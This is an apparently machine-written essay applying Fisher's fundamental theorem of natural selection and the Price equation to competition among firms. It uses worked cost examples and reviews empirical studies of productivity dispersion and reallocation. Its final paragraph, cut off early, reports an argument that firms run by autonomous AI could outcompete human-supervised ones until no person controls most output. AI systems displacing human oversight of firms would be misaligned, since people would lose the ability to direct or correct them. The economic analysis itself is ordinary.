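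This measure of speed comes from information theory. Suppose someone guesses which firm made a unit of output, using the old market shares as the odds. The relative information between the old and new shares measures how much those odds need to change. For the three firms it is about 0.0031 after one year and 0.0128 after two, where learning the result of a fair coin toss counts as 0.69. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the information, as it does for any steady movement of shares over a short period. The squared speed determines how sharply the curve of information against time bends upwards.

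*Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) links the variance in fitness to the information in changing frequencies. In organisms, genes carry only part of that information to the next generation, whereas firms that keep their methods retain all of it. Frank left open whether the link is a deep fact about selection or just an interesting analogy.

Fast-moving market shares don't show that an industry is getting better. Suppose customers took a high price as a sign of quality, and each extra dollar of cost raised a firm's growth rate by one percentage point instead of lowering it. The variance of growth rates would still be 0.0061 and the shares would move just as fast, but mean cost would rise by 61 cents a year.

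The shares need not move towards a final state either. Slides that accompany the article, also titled *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, describe male side-blotched lizards of three colours. Orange males beat blue, blue beat yellow and yellow beat orange, so the mix of colours can keep changing without any colour winning. The slides list restaurant chains among the things the theorem covers, and the shares of three chains could keep changing in the same way if the first drew customers from the second, the second from the third and the third from the first.

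### Whether the principle is more than accounting

A result that holds for every industry may seem to explain nothing about any particular one. Van Veelen and colleagues make this objection to Price's equation, of which Fisher's principle is a special case, in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012). They call the equation "just an identity" because its two sides match whatever numbers one puts in. They compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the other side.

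They worry that an identity can hide assumptions. They examine another biologist's claim, derived with Price's equation, that any model of selection between groups can be restated as selection for helping relatives. They show that the claim is false in a simple model of their own, but add that stating extra assumptions can usually repair such results.

The objection applies to part of the theory of market selection. The replicator equation is arithmetic, and Baez's theorem follows from it with no further assumptions about competition. Baez shows that almost any set of quantities whose rates of change depend only on one another can be written in the form the theorem requires, so no observation of a market could contradict the theorem.

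In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) replies that he himself called the equation a tautology in 1995. He accepts that it solves no problem that other methods cannot, but points out that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. For Frank, the main benefit of a good form is that it shows which details do not matter. For example, the algebra shows that the falling price has no effect on mean cost, which would be hard to guess from the firms' growth rates, since all of them change.

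The identity also limits how fast selection can lower mean cost, regardless of why firms grow. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. Among the three firms, the standard deviation is 0.078 a year for growth rates and 7.81 dollars for costs, so selection can lower mean cost by at most 0.078 × 7.81 = 0.61 dollars a year. It reaches that limit here because growth depends on cost alone. If mean cost in an industry with the same two standard deviations were falling by 2 dollars a year, at least 1.39 dollars of that would have to come from changes inside firms, or from entry and exit.

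Van Veelen and colleagues also object that the covariance in Price's equation is not a real covariance, because it doesn't come from a probability model. Andersen and Holm answer that it is the covariance of a whole population, not an estimate from a sample. This is a good answer when an economist has data on every firm in an industry, but an economist with data on only some of the firms still has to allow for sampling error.

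Inferring a cause from a description is harder. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka argue that we can infer causes from the equation only if we first assume how they work. Low cost and fast growth may go together because one causes the other, or because both result from something else, such as good management.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose a new tax adds 10 dollars to the 80-dollar firm's unit cost and nothing to its rivals'. If cost determines growth, the firm's growth rate drops from 20 to 10 percent at a price of 100 dollars. If good management produces both the low cost and the fast growth, and the firm can finance its expansion in other ways, it may keep growing at 20 percent. The data from before the tax could be identical in both cases, including the variance and the value of f.

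Okasha and Otsuka also show that selection and change within members do not always make separate contributions that add up to the total change. For example, suppose the three firms grow by 0, 10 and 20 percent over a year, and the 80-dollar firm also cuts its unit cost by 2 dollars.

| What happens during the year | Fall in mean cost |
|---|---|
| Both selection and the cost cut | $1.02 |
| Selection without the cost cut | $0.57 |
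| The cost cut without selection | $0.40 |

The fall would have been 62 cents smaller without selection and 45 cents smaller without the cost cut. These differences add up to $1.07, five cents more than the actual fall, because five cents of the fall required both the cost cut and the firm's larger share and are therefore counted twice. Any accounting method has to assign those five cents somewhere, and the data don't determine where.

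Metcalfe regarded Fisher's principle as general statistics, not as an analogy with biology. According to Foster, he thought that competitive selection works differently in economies than in biology, and stressed that storing and spreading knowledge matters more in economies. His view answers the complaint that firms are not organisms, because the algebra does not require them to be, but it does not answer van Veelen and colleagues' complaint that the algebra fits everything. Metcalfe's *Accounting for Evolution* (2004) also presents the study of populations as three sets of "accounts", one of which is Price's theorem.

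The principle becomes a causal claim when economists add a theory of why firms grow, such as the reinvestment rule that sets f at 0.01 in the three-firm example. If the price of capacity halved, f would double to 0.02, and mean cost would fall by 1.22 dollars a year instead of 0.61. That prediction could be wrong, for instance if firms paid out the savings as dividends instead of expanding faster.

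## When the most efficient firms are not the ones that grow fastest

Under the reinvestment rule, the firms with the lowest costs always grow fastest. If some owners reinvest more than others, or if expensive producers make better goods, low-cost firms may grow more slowly than their rivals. Selection can then raise an industry's average cost.

### From variance to covariance

As long as each firm's unit cost is fixed, the rate of change in mean cost is the covariance of cost with growth:

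d(mean h)/dt = Cov(g, h).

To compare this with −f × Var(h), split each firm's growth rate into a part that depends on its cost and a remainder, e, for everything else:

g = f(price − h) + e.

All firms sell at the same price, so the price drops out of the covariance:

Cov(g, h) = −f × Var(h) + Cov(e, h).

If growth depends on cost alone and all firms respond to it alike, e is zero and the variance formula is exact. Otherwise the last term remains, unless e is unrelated to cost. That term is positive when high-cost firms have some other advantage, and if it exceeds f × Var(h), mean cost rises.

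Metcalfe and Ramlogan write that "evolution is a matter of correlation as well as variation". The spread of firms' costs and growth rates limits how fast mean cost can change, and the correlation between the two determines whether mean cost rises or falls.

### A case in which selection raises average cost

Suppose two firms each supply half of a market in which the price is 110 dollars.

| Unit cost (h) | Market share (s) | Margin | Growth per dollar of margin | Growth rate (g) | Change in share per year |
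|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.5 | $30 | 0.002 | 6% | −0.01 |
| $100 | 0.5 | $10 | 0.01 | 10% | +0.01 |

Suppose capacity costs 50 dollars per unit of annual output, the 80-dollar firm reinvests a tenth of its profit, and the 100-dollar firm reinvests half. The first firm earns 30 dollars per unit and spends 3 on expansion, while the second earns 10 and spends 5.

Mean cost is 90 dollars and mean growth is 8 percent, so

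Cov(g, h) = 0.5 × (−0.02) × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

Mean cost rises by 20 cents a year, because one percentage point of the market moves each year to the high-cost firm, which spends 20 dollars more per unit. With f set at 0.006, the average of the two firms' values, the variance formula would give a fall of 60 cents. The covariance of cost with the remainder e adds 80 cents, which turns the fall into the 20-cent rise. If the price stayed at 110 dollars, the high-cost firm would have 90 percent of the market after 55 years, and mean cost would be 98 dollars.

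Mean growth still rises, initially by 0.04 percentage points a year, which is the variance of the two growth rates.

### When firms differ in how much they invest

Metcalfe's 2010 model combines differences in unit cost with differences in the propensity to invest, and he argued that selection in two dimensions differs fundamentally from selection in one. The two firms illustrate one difference. When all firms share the same f, the price has no effect on market shares. Here, a one-dollar price increase adds one percentage point to the high-cost firm's growth rate but only 0.2 points to the low-cost firm's. Both grow by 5 percent at a price of 105 dollars, with the high-cost firm growing faster above that price and the low-cost firm growing faster below it.

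The price in turn depends on how fast demand grows. If firms adjust the price until the industry's output grows as fast as demand, the two firms start out as follows.

| Growth of demand | Price | Growth of $80 firm | Growth of $100 firm | Change in mean cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $96.67 | 3.3% | −3.3% | −$0.33 |
| 5% | $105.00 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 8% | $110.00 | 6% | 10% | +$0.20 |
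| 12% | $116.67 | 7.3% | 16.7% | +$0.47 |

The low-cost firm wins in a stagnant market and loses in a booming one, although neither firm has changed.

Customers may still gain when the high-cost firm wins, even though the industry then uses more resources per unit than it has to. If demand grows by 8 percent a year, the price falls gradually from 110 to 108 dollars as that firm takes over, because it needs a margin of only 8 dollars to keep up with demand. The low-cost firm on its own would need a margin of 40 dollars, which would put the price at 120.

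Kaniovski (2005), in *Product Differentiation and Competitive Selection*, obtained a similar result for a market of limited size in which firms must keep replacing worn-out capital. Each firm has a break-even price, at which it invests just enough to maintain its capacity. This price equals its unit cost plus the rate at which capital wears out divided by its f. If a tenth of capital wears out each year, the break-even price is 80 + 0.1/0.002 = 130 dollars for the low-cost firm and 100 + 0.1/0.01 = 110 dollars for the high-cost one. The firm with the lower break-even price expands until it has pushed the market price down to that level. At 110 dollars, the low-cost firm shrinks by 4 percent a year even though it earns three times its rival's margin on each unit.

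In Kaniovski's model, two firms that sell identical products can coexist only if their break-even prices are exactly equal. Differences between their products make coexistence much easier. Suppose each firm can charge 200 dollars, minus one dollar for each unit it sells and 50 cents for each unit its rival sells. Output then settles at about 33 units for the low-cost firm and 73 for the high-cost firm, which charge 130 and 110 dollars respectively. The variance of cost is still 86, but neither firm grows, so the covariance is zero and mean cost stays at 93.75 dollars. Kaniovski suggests that this survival of inefficient firms may be the main reason real firms differ so much.

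### When costs depend on growth or size

Metcalfe's 1994 article dropped the assumption that unit costs are fixed. It distinguished several kinds of increasing returns and combined Fisher's principle with an idea of the economists Nicholas Kaldor and P. J. Verdoorn, that productivity rises faster where output grows faster. The change in mean cost then has a second term:

d(mean h)/dt = Cov(g, h) + mean(dh/dt).

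The three firms with unit costs of 100, 90 and 80 dollars grow by 0, 10 and 20 percent a year. If each 1 percent of growth lowers a firm's unit cost by 0.1 percent, cost falls by 1.60 dollars a year at the lowest-cost firm, by 0.90 dollars at the middle one and not at all at the highest-cost one. The average of these reductions, weighted by market share, is 0.59 dollars. Selection lowers mean cost by another 0.61 dollars, so mean cost falls by 1.20 dollars a year in total.

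Growth also widens the gap between the firms. The variance of cost initially rises by 12.7 a year, compared with 2.76 when costs are fixed, so selection speeds up much more than it otherwise would. Metcalfe, Foster and Ramlogan (2003), in *Adaptive Economic Growth*, extend this kind of feedback to a whole economy. In their model, growing output makes industries more productive, which raises incomes and therefore demand for each industry's output.

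If unit cost falls as output rises, a firm with a worse method can win because it started out larger. Suppose two firms each have fixed overheads of 900,000 dollars a year. The larger makes 90,000 units a year at a running cost of 80 dollars each, and overheads add 10 dollars per unit, for a unit cost of 90 dollars. The smaller makes 30,000 units at a running cost of 70 dollars each, but overheads add 30 dollars per unit, for a unit cost of 100 dollars. If both firms made the same number of units, the smaller firm's would be 10 dollars cheaper each.

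If total sales stay at 120,000 units and both firms have an f of 0.01, the price is 92.50 dollars, equal to mean cost. The larger firm grows by 2.5 percent a year. The smaller firm shrinks by 7.5 percent, which raises its overheads per unit and puts it further behind.

In this example the firm with the lower unit cost grows faster, as Fisher's principle assumes, but mean cost initially rises by 19 cents a year. Selection lowers it by 19 cents, while changes in the firms' own costs raise it by 38. Mean cost rises because each unit that moves to the larger firm costs 10 dollars more to make there, and the smaller firm's overheads don't fall. If the smaller firm eventually closes, mean cost drops to 87.50 dollars. If the smaller firm had started with more than about 35 percent of the market, it would have won instead and could have supplied everyone at 77.50 dollars.

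### What competition maximizes

In 2002, Metcalfe examined whether competition is optimal in any sense. He concluded that when firms differ in more than one characteristic, "competition does not select in general the most efficient firm" (quoted in Kaniovski). Average efficiency does not always rise either. But Metcalfe also used a theorem by the geneticist Motoo Kimura to show that competition maximizes the rate of change of the average selective characteristics, meaning those that affect growth.

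Kimura introduced his maximum principle in 1958, according to *On Kimura's maximum principle in the genetical theory of natural selection* (Edwards, 1974). According to *On an Extremum Principle in the Genetic Theory of Natural-Selection* (Narain, 1993), the principle is that selection changes gene frequencies so that fitness increases as much as possible for a given distance between one generation's frequencies and the next's. Without the fixed distance, the principle would be false, because in a market, mean growth would rise most if the fastest-growing firm received the whole market at once.

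The measure of distance for firms is the sum of (ds/dt)²/s, as in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Kimura's constraint fixes this sum at the value that selection produces, which is the variance of growth rates (0.0061 for the three firms). The table compares selection with two other shifts of the same size, holding each firm's growth rate fixed.

| Shift in market share, in percentage points per year | $100 firm | $90 firm | $80 firm | Rise in mean growth, in percentage points per year |
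|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | −3.50 | +0.90 | +2.60 | 0.61 |
| From the $100 firm to the $80 firm only | −2.95 | 0 | +2.95 | 0.59 |
| From the $100 firm to the $90 firm only | −3.38 | +3.38 | 0 | 0.34 |

The proof begins with the rise in mean growth, which equals the covariance between firms' growth rates and the proportional changes in their shares. The constraint fixes the variance of those changes, so the covariance is largest when they are perfectly correlated with growth rates. The replicator equation guarantees this because it makes each proportional change equal to g − mean g. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) makes the same argument geometrically: selection moves a population in the direction that raises mean fitness most steeply.

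The result depends on how one measures distance. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) notes that Kimura's principle is a precise theorem only for this special measure. If distance were the plain sum of squared changes, moving 3.15 points of market share from the 100-dollar firm to the 80-dollar firm would be as large a shift as the one selection makes, and it would raise mean growth by 0.63 points. The paper adds that the principle can fail when each type's fitness depends on the shares of the others, as in a market where the mix of firms affects the price.

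Even where the theorem applies, it is a weak defence of competition. With two firms, the constraint allows only two shifts. In the example with equal shares and a price of 110 dollars, either firm could gain one percentage point a year. Selection makes the shift that raises mean growth, but that shift also raises mean cost by 20 cents. Competition maximizes the gain in whatever makes firms grow, which may be low cost, a habit of reinvesting or a combination of the two.

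Treating the distance as a constraint is also odd, since nothing outside the market fixes it in advance. Ewens proposed a version that reverses the two quantities, in which selection makes the smallest change that would produce a given partial increase in mean fitness. Raising mean growth by 0.61 points only by shifting market share from the 100-dollar firm to the 80-dollar firm would take a distance of 0.0065, compared with 0.0061 under selection.

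### Separating direct from indirect selection

If growth depends on several characteristics, a rise in mean cost doesn't show that high cost helps firms grow. High-cost firms may have another characteristic that does. Holm and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a method that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983.

Suppose the firms in an industry differ in cost and quality but all charge the same price, because customers are willing to queue for the better goods.

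| Unit cost | Quality | Share of output | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | Low | 0.4 | 10% |
| $80 | High | 0.1 | 30% |
| $100 | Low | 0.1 | 0% |
| $100 | High | 0.4 | 20% |

Among firms of the same quality, those with lower costs grow 10 percentage points faster. But most high-cost firms make high-quality goods, and high quality adds 20 points to growth. The covariance between growth and cost, Cov(g, h), is therefore +0.1, so mean cost rises by 10 cents a year.

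An ordinary regression of growth on cost has a slope of +0.001, as if each extra dollar of cost helped a firm grow. A partial regression estimates the slope for each characteristic with the others held constant. It gives −0.005 per dollar of cost and +0.2 for high quality. Holm and colleagues multiply the slope for cost by the variance of cost to get direct selection, and the slope for quality by the covariance of cost and quality to get indirect selection:

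d(mean h)/dt = (−0.005 × 100) + (0.2 × 3) = −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1.

Direct selection lowers mean cost by 50 cents a year, but indirect selection through quality raises it by 60 cents. By the same calculation, the market share of high-quality goods rises by 3.5 percentage points a year, compared with 5 points if quality were unrelated to cost.

Each additional characteristic adds another indirect term. The terms always add up to the total selection effect, because the errors in a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with the characteristics in it. But the method can separate only measured characteristics. An economist without data on quality would be left with the misleading slope of +0.001. In the two-firm example, there are too few firms to estimate separate slopes for cost and reinvestment.

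Holm and colleagues used simulations to find out how often selection is "confounded", meaning that a characteristic's average moves in the opposite direction to its partial slope. Each simulated industry had 100 firms of equal size with three characteristics. Firms grew faster the closer their first characteristic was to zero and the more they had of the other two. Holm and colleagues raised the correlation between the first characteristic and one of the others in steps from 0.1 to 0.9.

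At low correlations between the characteristics, averages and slopes usually agreed. At higher ones, the average of the first characteristic kept rising even though, other things equal, firms with more of it grew more slowly. Confounding occasionally occurred even without a built-in correlation in the simulation, because characteristics can be correlated by chance among 100 firms. The second characteristic always moved in the direction selection favoured, but at high correlations the size of its movement did not indicate how strongly selection acted on it.

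Holm and colleagues illustrate this with administrative departments. If there is a best size for such a department, and firms with larger ones also tend to have higher wage costs, selection for low wage costs can shrink the average department below its best size. An observer who assumed that competition had produced the best size would then underestimate how much administration a firm needs.

Growth can also affect cost. Holm and colleagues point out that a firm expanding in an imperfect labour market has to offer higher wages to attract workers, which raises its unit cost. Part of the high cost of fast-growing firms is then a result of their growth. A regression of growth on cost would therefore understate the advantage of low cost, even if it controlled for every other characteristic of the firms.

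## What firm data show about variance and the speed of selection

To forecast how fast selection will improve an industry, an economist has to measure how widely its firms differ in efficiency and how much faster the efficient ones grow. Statistical agencies publish good figures on the differences in efficiency. Estimates of efficient firms' growth advantage are scarcer and mostly small, and economists disagree about how much productivity growth comes from selection.

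Most datasets record productivity instead of unit cost. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, which makes it the closer counterpart of low unit cost. Economists usually take the natural logarithm of productivity, so that equal percentage gaps count equally. The principle then becomes

d(mean log productivity)/dt = response × variance of log productivity.

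The response is how much higher a firm's growth rate is for each additional unit of log productivity. It replaces the selection intensity f.

### How widely productivity varies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) reports the spread of productivity within each of 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. Its main measure compares an establishment (a single factory or other site) at the 75th percentile of its industry with one at the 25th. The table shows the average across the 86 industries, with larger establishments given more weight.

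| Measure | Ratio of 75th to 25th percentile, 1987 | Ratio, 2021 | Approximate variance of log productivity, 1987 | Approximate variance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.58 | 1.63 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The variances are calculated as if log productivity were normally distributed, which the Bureau says is roughly true. They are too low if the real distributions have fatter tails.

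The variance of total factor productivity is only about a quarter of the variance of labour productivity. One reason is that automation raises a factory's output per hour of labour even when the machines cost as much as the labour they save, which leaves the factory with no cost advantage.

Productivity dispersion also differs across industries. In 2021 the ratio for output per hour was 3.4 in the tenth most dispersed industry and 1.9 in the tenth least dispersed. The first industry's variance was nearly four times the second's, so if firm growth responded equally strongly to productivity in both, selection would raise average productivity nearly four times as fast in the first.

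The Bureau compares beverage makers, which had one of the widest spreads in total factor productivity, with makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, which had one of the narrowest. From 1987 to 2021, productivity rose by 23 percent in beverages and by 2 percent in vehicle bodies and trailers. This fits the principle, but two industries are too few to test it, and part of the period fits it poorly. Between 2013 and 2020, productivity in beverages fell by 16 percent, although the better establishments were still about twice as productive as the worse ones.

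The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* adds figures for retail at five-year intervals from 1987 to 2017, including the fraction of each industry's variance that lies between shops of the same firm. That part of the variance can raise productivity only if firms expand their better shops faster than their worse ones.

### How much faster productive firms grow

With variances this large, selection would be fast even if firms' growth responded only weakly to their productivity. The variance of output per hour is 0.48, so selection would raise average output per hour by 1 percent a year if a firm twice as productive as another grew only 1.4 percentage points a year faster. Total factor productivity has a variance of 0.13, so the same 1 percent gain would require a difference of 5.3 points.

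A difference of 1.4 points is hard to see in data on individual firms. Suppose annual growth rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points because of contracts won and lost, product launches and luck. The correlation between productivity and growth would then be about 0.06, and productivity would explain only 0.3 percent of the variance in growth rates. Finding that productivity explains little of firms' growth therefore doesn't show that selection is slow.

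Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, found that the correlation between a Danish firm's labour productivity in 2007 and its employment growth over the next three years was 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83 percent of the rise in average productivity. Holm argues that even inefficient selection can change average productivity a lot if the variance among firms is large enough.

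The 83 percent includes shifts between industries as well as competition between rivals, because the calculation treats the whole economy as one population. When Holm examined the same years one at a time and separated the industries, about half of the selection effect came from workers moving between industries. Using firms' ranks in productivity and growth also gave a higher correlation, 0.18, so a few extreme firms may hide much of the relationship.

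Other studies have mostly found the response weak. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues used large panels of Italian and French industrial firms to examine both steps of the reinvestment rule, from efficiency to profit and from profit to growth. More efficient firms were persistently more profitable, as the rule requires, but growth had little or no relationship with either productivity or profitability.

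Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2013), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, also found a weak relationship between firms' productivity and their growth in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was stronger among small and medium-sized firms. Changes in a firm's relative productivity affected its growth more than the level did. This fits the principle poorly, because the principle ties the speed of selection to the variance in productivity levels.

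Canadian manufacturing shows the same pattern over longer periods. *Competition, Firm Turnover and Productivity Growth* (Baldwin and Gu, 2006) compares firms that gained market share over a decade with those that lost it. In the table, 100 represents the losing firms' productivity at the start of each decade.

| Firms that stayed in business | 1979 | 1989 | | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
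| Gained market share | 92 | 119 | | 87 | 134 |
| Lost market share | 100 | 110 | | 100 | 118 |

The firms that gained share were less productive than the others at the start of the decade and more productive by the end. In regressions, initial productivity had no statistically significant relationship with later gains in share. An economist who applied Fisher's principle to the variance in 1989, with an f taken from the theory of investment, would have predicted a shift that did not happen. Output moved to firms that were about to improve, or that improved because they were growing.

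More productive firms may be more likely to survive even if they do not grow faster. In *Productivity and Market Selection of French Manufacturing Firms in the Nineties*, Bellone, Musso and Quéré (2006) studied 14 French industries from 1990 to 2002 and found that selection favoured the more productive firms. Selection was harsher on young firms, which failed after falling only slightly behind in productivity.

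### Tests of how market shares move

Since the replicator equation is only arithmetic, researchers test whether some measure of efficiency or quality predicts which firms gain share.

In *Micro-heterogeneity and aggregate productivity development in the German manufacturing sector*, Cantner and Krüger (2008) studied firms in 11 German industries between 1981 and 1998. According to Holm, selection contributed more than 30 percent of productivity growth in some of these industries in 1990–1998, but generally less in the 1980s. The tendency for productive firms to gain share was weak, and Krüger could not consistently confirm it in a follow-up study.

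The evidence is clearer in a much narrower market. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner (2012), in *Product quality, product price, and share dynamics in the German compact car market*, found that models well below the market's average fitness lost share, while those above it gained. "Fitness" here means a model's appeal in quality and price, not its growth rate. Buyers of compact cars choose among similar products, and the measure includes quality, which productivity data tend to miss. The result is good evidence that customers select among products, but it doesn't show that the makers with the lowest costs gain share.

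Defining the market is a large part of the difficulty. Holm points out that firms sell in several markets at once and compete with imports that national data leave out. If two firms are rivals, one firm's gain should tend to be the other's loss. Holm cites a 2007 study by Sutton that found that changes in market share were independent of one another in most industries. Coad and Teruel found the expected negative relationship in 2013 with a more careful statistical method, but the growth of the whole market affected a firm far more than the growth of its rivals did.

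### More variance and a weaker response in the United States

The variance in productivity shocks and the response of employment to productivity can move in opposite directions. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) examined whether fewer American jobs now move between businesses because the shocks that make one business more productive than another had become smaller, or because businesses had begun to react less to them. They found that the dispersion of shocks had risen, while the response of a business's employment to its productivity had weakened. The weaker response can account for a significant part of the decline in job movement, and they found suggestive evidence that it also held back productivity.

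In an earlier version of the article, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) found that the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 was about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two-thirds of its peak in the economy as a whole. Decker and colleagues thought rising adjustment frictions could explain the weaker response. These frictions include anything that makes it more costly to hire, dismiss or expand.

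The speed of selection is the variance multiplied by the response, so halving the response cancels a doubling of the variance. But the variance rose by much less than that. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the variance of output per hour within manufacturing industries was about 30 percent higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. If the response had halved throughout manufacturing, and not only among young high-tech firms, selection would have slowed to 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of its earlier speed. Someone who looked only at the variance would have expected selection to speed up by 30 percent.

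A weak response can also cause a high variance, because selection then takes longer to remove inefficient firms. In the example of three firms with unit costs of 100, 90 and 80 dollars, the variance falls from 61 to 25 in 20 years. If f were half as large, the variance after 20 years would still be 59, and mean cost would be 86.50 dollars instead of 82.36. A wide spread of productivity may therefore indicate that little selection has taken place. A weak response probably does not fully explain the spread in the United States, where the shocks also became more dispersed.

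In some industries, a rise in variance comes before faster improvement. In *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2021) found support, especially in high-tech industries, for the idea that a wave of new firms first widens the spread of productivity and later brings faster growth and a narrower spread. Selection would produce this sequence if entrants tried many methods and those with the best methods then expanded. Imitation would also produce it, since laggards that copy the leaders raise the average and narrow the spread without any change in market shares.

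### How much productivity growth comes from shifting shares

Economists also start with observed productivity growth and divide it into "within" and "between" effects. The split depends heavily on whether they weight firms by employment or by output.

Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and make 100 machines a year. Over a decade, one firm doubles its output with the same workers, and the other stays as it was. The industry's output per worker rises from 1 machine a year to 1.5. Each firm still has half the workers, so if firms are weighted by employment, the whole increase counts as change within the first firm.

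However, the first firm's share of output has risen from a half to two-thirds. Baldwin and Gu calculate what output per worker would have been if output shares had stayed the same. Each firm would then make 150 of the 300 machines, the first with 75 workers and the second with 150, and output per worker would be 300/225 = 1.33. By this method, two-thirds of the increase comes from change within the first firm and one-third from the shift in output.

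Baldwin and Gu prefer output weights because firms compete for customers, not for shares of the workforce. They applied their method and two standard methods that use employment weights to Canadian manufacturing firms. Of the two standard methods, Griliches and Regev's averages each firm's share and productivity over the period, while Lucia Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's uses the values at the start.

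| Source of labour productivity growth, 1989–1999 | Baldwin and Gu | Griliches and Regev | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change within continuing firms | 31% | 66% | 66% |
| Shifts among continuing firms | 40% | −2% | 3% |
| Entry, exit and mergers | 29% | 36% | 31% |

The results for 1979–1989 are similar. The within-firm share is 28 percent by Baldwin and Gu's method and 73 and 77 percent by the other two. The methods give roughly the same results for entry, exit and mergers, and almost all of the difference between them concerns firms that stayed in business.

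The employment-weighted shifts are close to zero because Canadian firms that became more productive did not expand output in proportion. Baldwin and Gu (2004), in *Industrial Competition, Shifts in Market Share and Productivity Growth*, estimated that an extra 1 percent of labour productivity went with an extra 0.62 percent of output. A plant whose productivity rose 10 percent more than its rivals' therefore increased output by about 6 percent more, so it gained market share even though its employment fell by about 4 percent relative to theirs.

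Other measurement choices also affect the estimates. Baldwin and Gu's figure of about 70 percent for all shifts, including entry and exit, falls to about 50 percent if improvements at firms that changed hands count as change within firms. They also suggest crediting competition with improvements by firms that gained share, which would raise the figure to more than 90 percent. In *Estimation of the contribution of labour reallocation to productivity growth in Canada*, Bérubé, Dostie and Vilhuber followed workers instead of output and attributed most productivity growth in Canadian manufacturing to improvements within firms. Movements of labour became more important after 2000.

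The 70 percent is weaker support for Fisher's principle than it seems, because Baldwin and Gu multiply each firm's gain in output share by its productivity at the end of the decade, whereas the principle uses productivity at the start. In the example of the two machine makers, the initial variance is zero, so the principle predicts no selection over the decade, but Baldwin and Gu's method attributes a third of the growth to the shift in output. The closest match to the principle is the part of Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's calculation that multiplies changes in employment share by initial productivity. That part contributed 10 percent of growth among Canadian firms in 1979–1989 and 2 percent in 1989–1999.

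A decade may be too long for this comparison. If the first machine maker had doubled its productivity in the first year and gained customers over the next nine, yearly calculations for those nine years would show an initial variance and a shift towards the better firm. Holm tested how much the length of the period matters by dividing 2000–2008 in several ways. Danish labour productivity rose by 16.8 percent in total, and the table gives the contributions in percentage points.

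| Periods | Selection among firms in the same industry | Change within firms |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight years | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Two of four years | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Four of two years | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Eight of one year | 17.2 | −3.7 |

Selection contributes 28 percent of the growth in the first row and slightly more than 100 percent in the last. Holm concludes that studies covering periods of different lengths are arguably not comparable at all.

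The state of the economy also affects selection. Using one-year periods, Holm found that selection among firms in the same industry added 3.9 points a year to Danish productivity in the slack years from 2000 to 2003. It added only 1.1 points a year in the expansion that followed, and about the same in the contraction after 2007. An economist who assumed that the response measured in the slack years was permanent would have predicted far too much selection for the rest of the decade.

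### Measurement error

Measurement errors raise the variance of productivity without adding any selection. Suppose the true variance is 0.09 and the true response of employment growth to productivity is 0.04, so selection raises average productivity by 0.36 percent a year. Random errors in recorded output add 0.03 to the variance. Because these errors are unrelated to employment growth, the measured response falls to 0.03. The product is still correct if both numbers come from the same data, since 0.03 × 0.12 also gives 0.36 percent. But combining the measured variance with a response of 0.04, taken from better data or from a theory of investment, would give a prediction of 0.48 percent.

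Worsening data could therefore produce both American findings, a higher variance and a weaker response, with no change in real selection, but this is probably not the main explanation. If errors alone had raised the variance by 30 percent, the measured response would have fallen by 23 percent, less than the fall of a third to a half among young high-tech firms. Errors in measuring productivity also cannot explain why fewer jobs moved between businesses.

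Mistakes in recorded employment distort estimates of selection more, because employment is used to calculate both productivity and growth. Suppose two identical firms each make 100 units with 100 workers every year, but the records mistakenly show only 80 workers at the first firm in one year and only 80 at the second in the next. The first firm appears to be 25 percent more productive than the second in the first year, and then to gain workers from it. When firms are weighted by employment, selection appears to raise productivity by 2.5 percent and change within firms appears to lower it by 2.5 percent, even though neither firm has changed.

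This kind of error enters eight times in eight one-year calculations but only once in a single eight-year calculation. This may partly explain why selection among Danish firms appears so strong in yearly data and change within them appears negative. With output weights, mistakes in recorded output have the opposite effect, because a firm whose recorded output is too low looks inefficient and then seems to grow. Holm notes that studies that try both kinds of weights find very weak selection with output weights, and such errors could contribute to the difference.

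Price differences among plants also weaken the measured response. Baldwin and Gu adjust every plant's sales with one price index for its industry, so a plant that charges 10 percent more than its rivals for the same product appears 10 percent more productive. But its higher price gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

Baldwin and Gu removed plants whose recorded productivity rose or fell more than 30-fold within a period, treating these as probable reporting errors. This excluded only 9 of the roughly 35,000 plants in the survey for 1988–1997. A plant whose productivity was mistakenly recorded as doubling would have stayed in. They also averaged the figures over two years at each end of the period, which made no meaningful difference to the results. Single-year errors thus seem to matter little over about a decade, but a firm's initial productivity is also a poor guide to its efficiency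 during most of a period that long.

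## What a large cost advantage from autonomous AI would do to market selection

Some researchers expect competition to push people out of running companies. Autonomous firms let AI systems run their operations, while supervised firms have people approve the decisions. On this argument, if autonomous firms have much lower unit costs, the variance of cost is large, so by Fisher's principle selection is fast, and most output soon comes from firms that no person controls.

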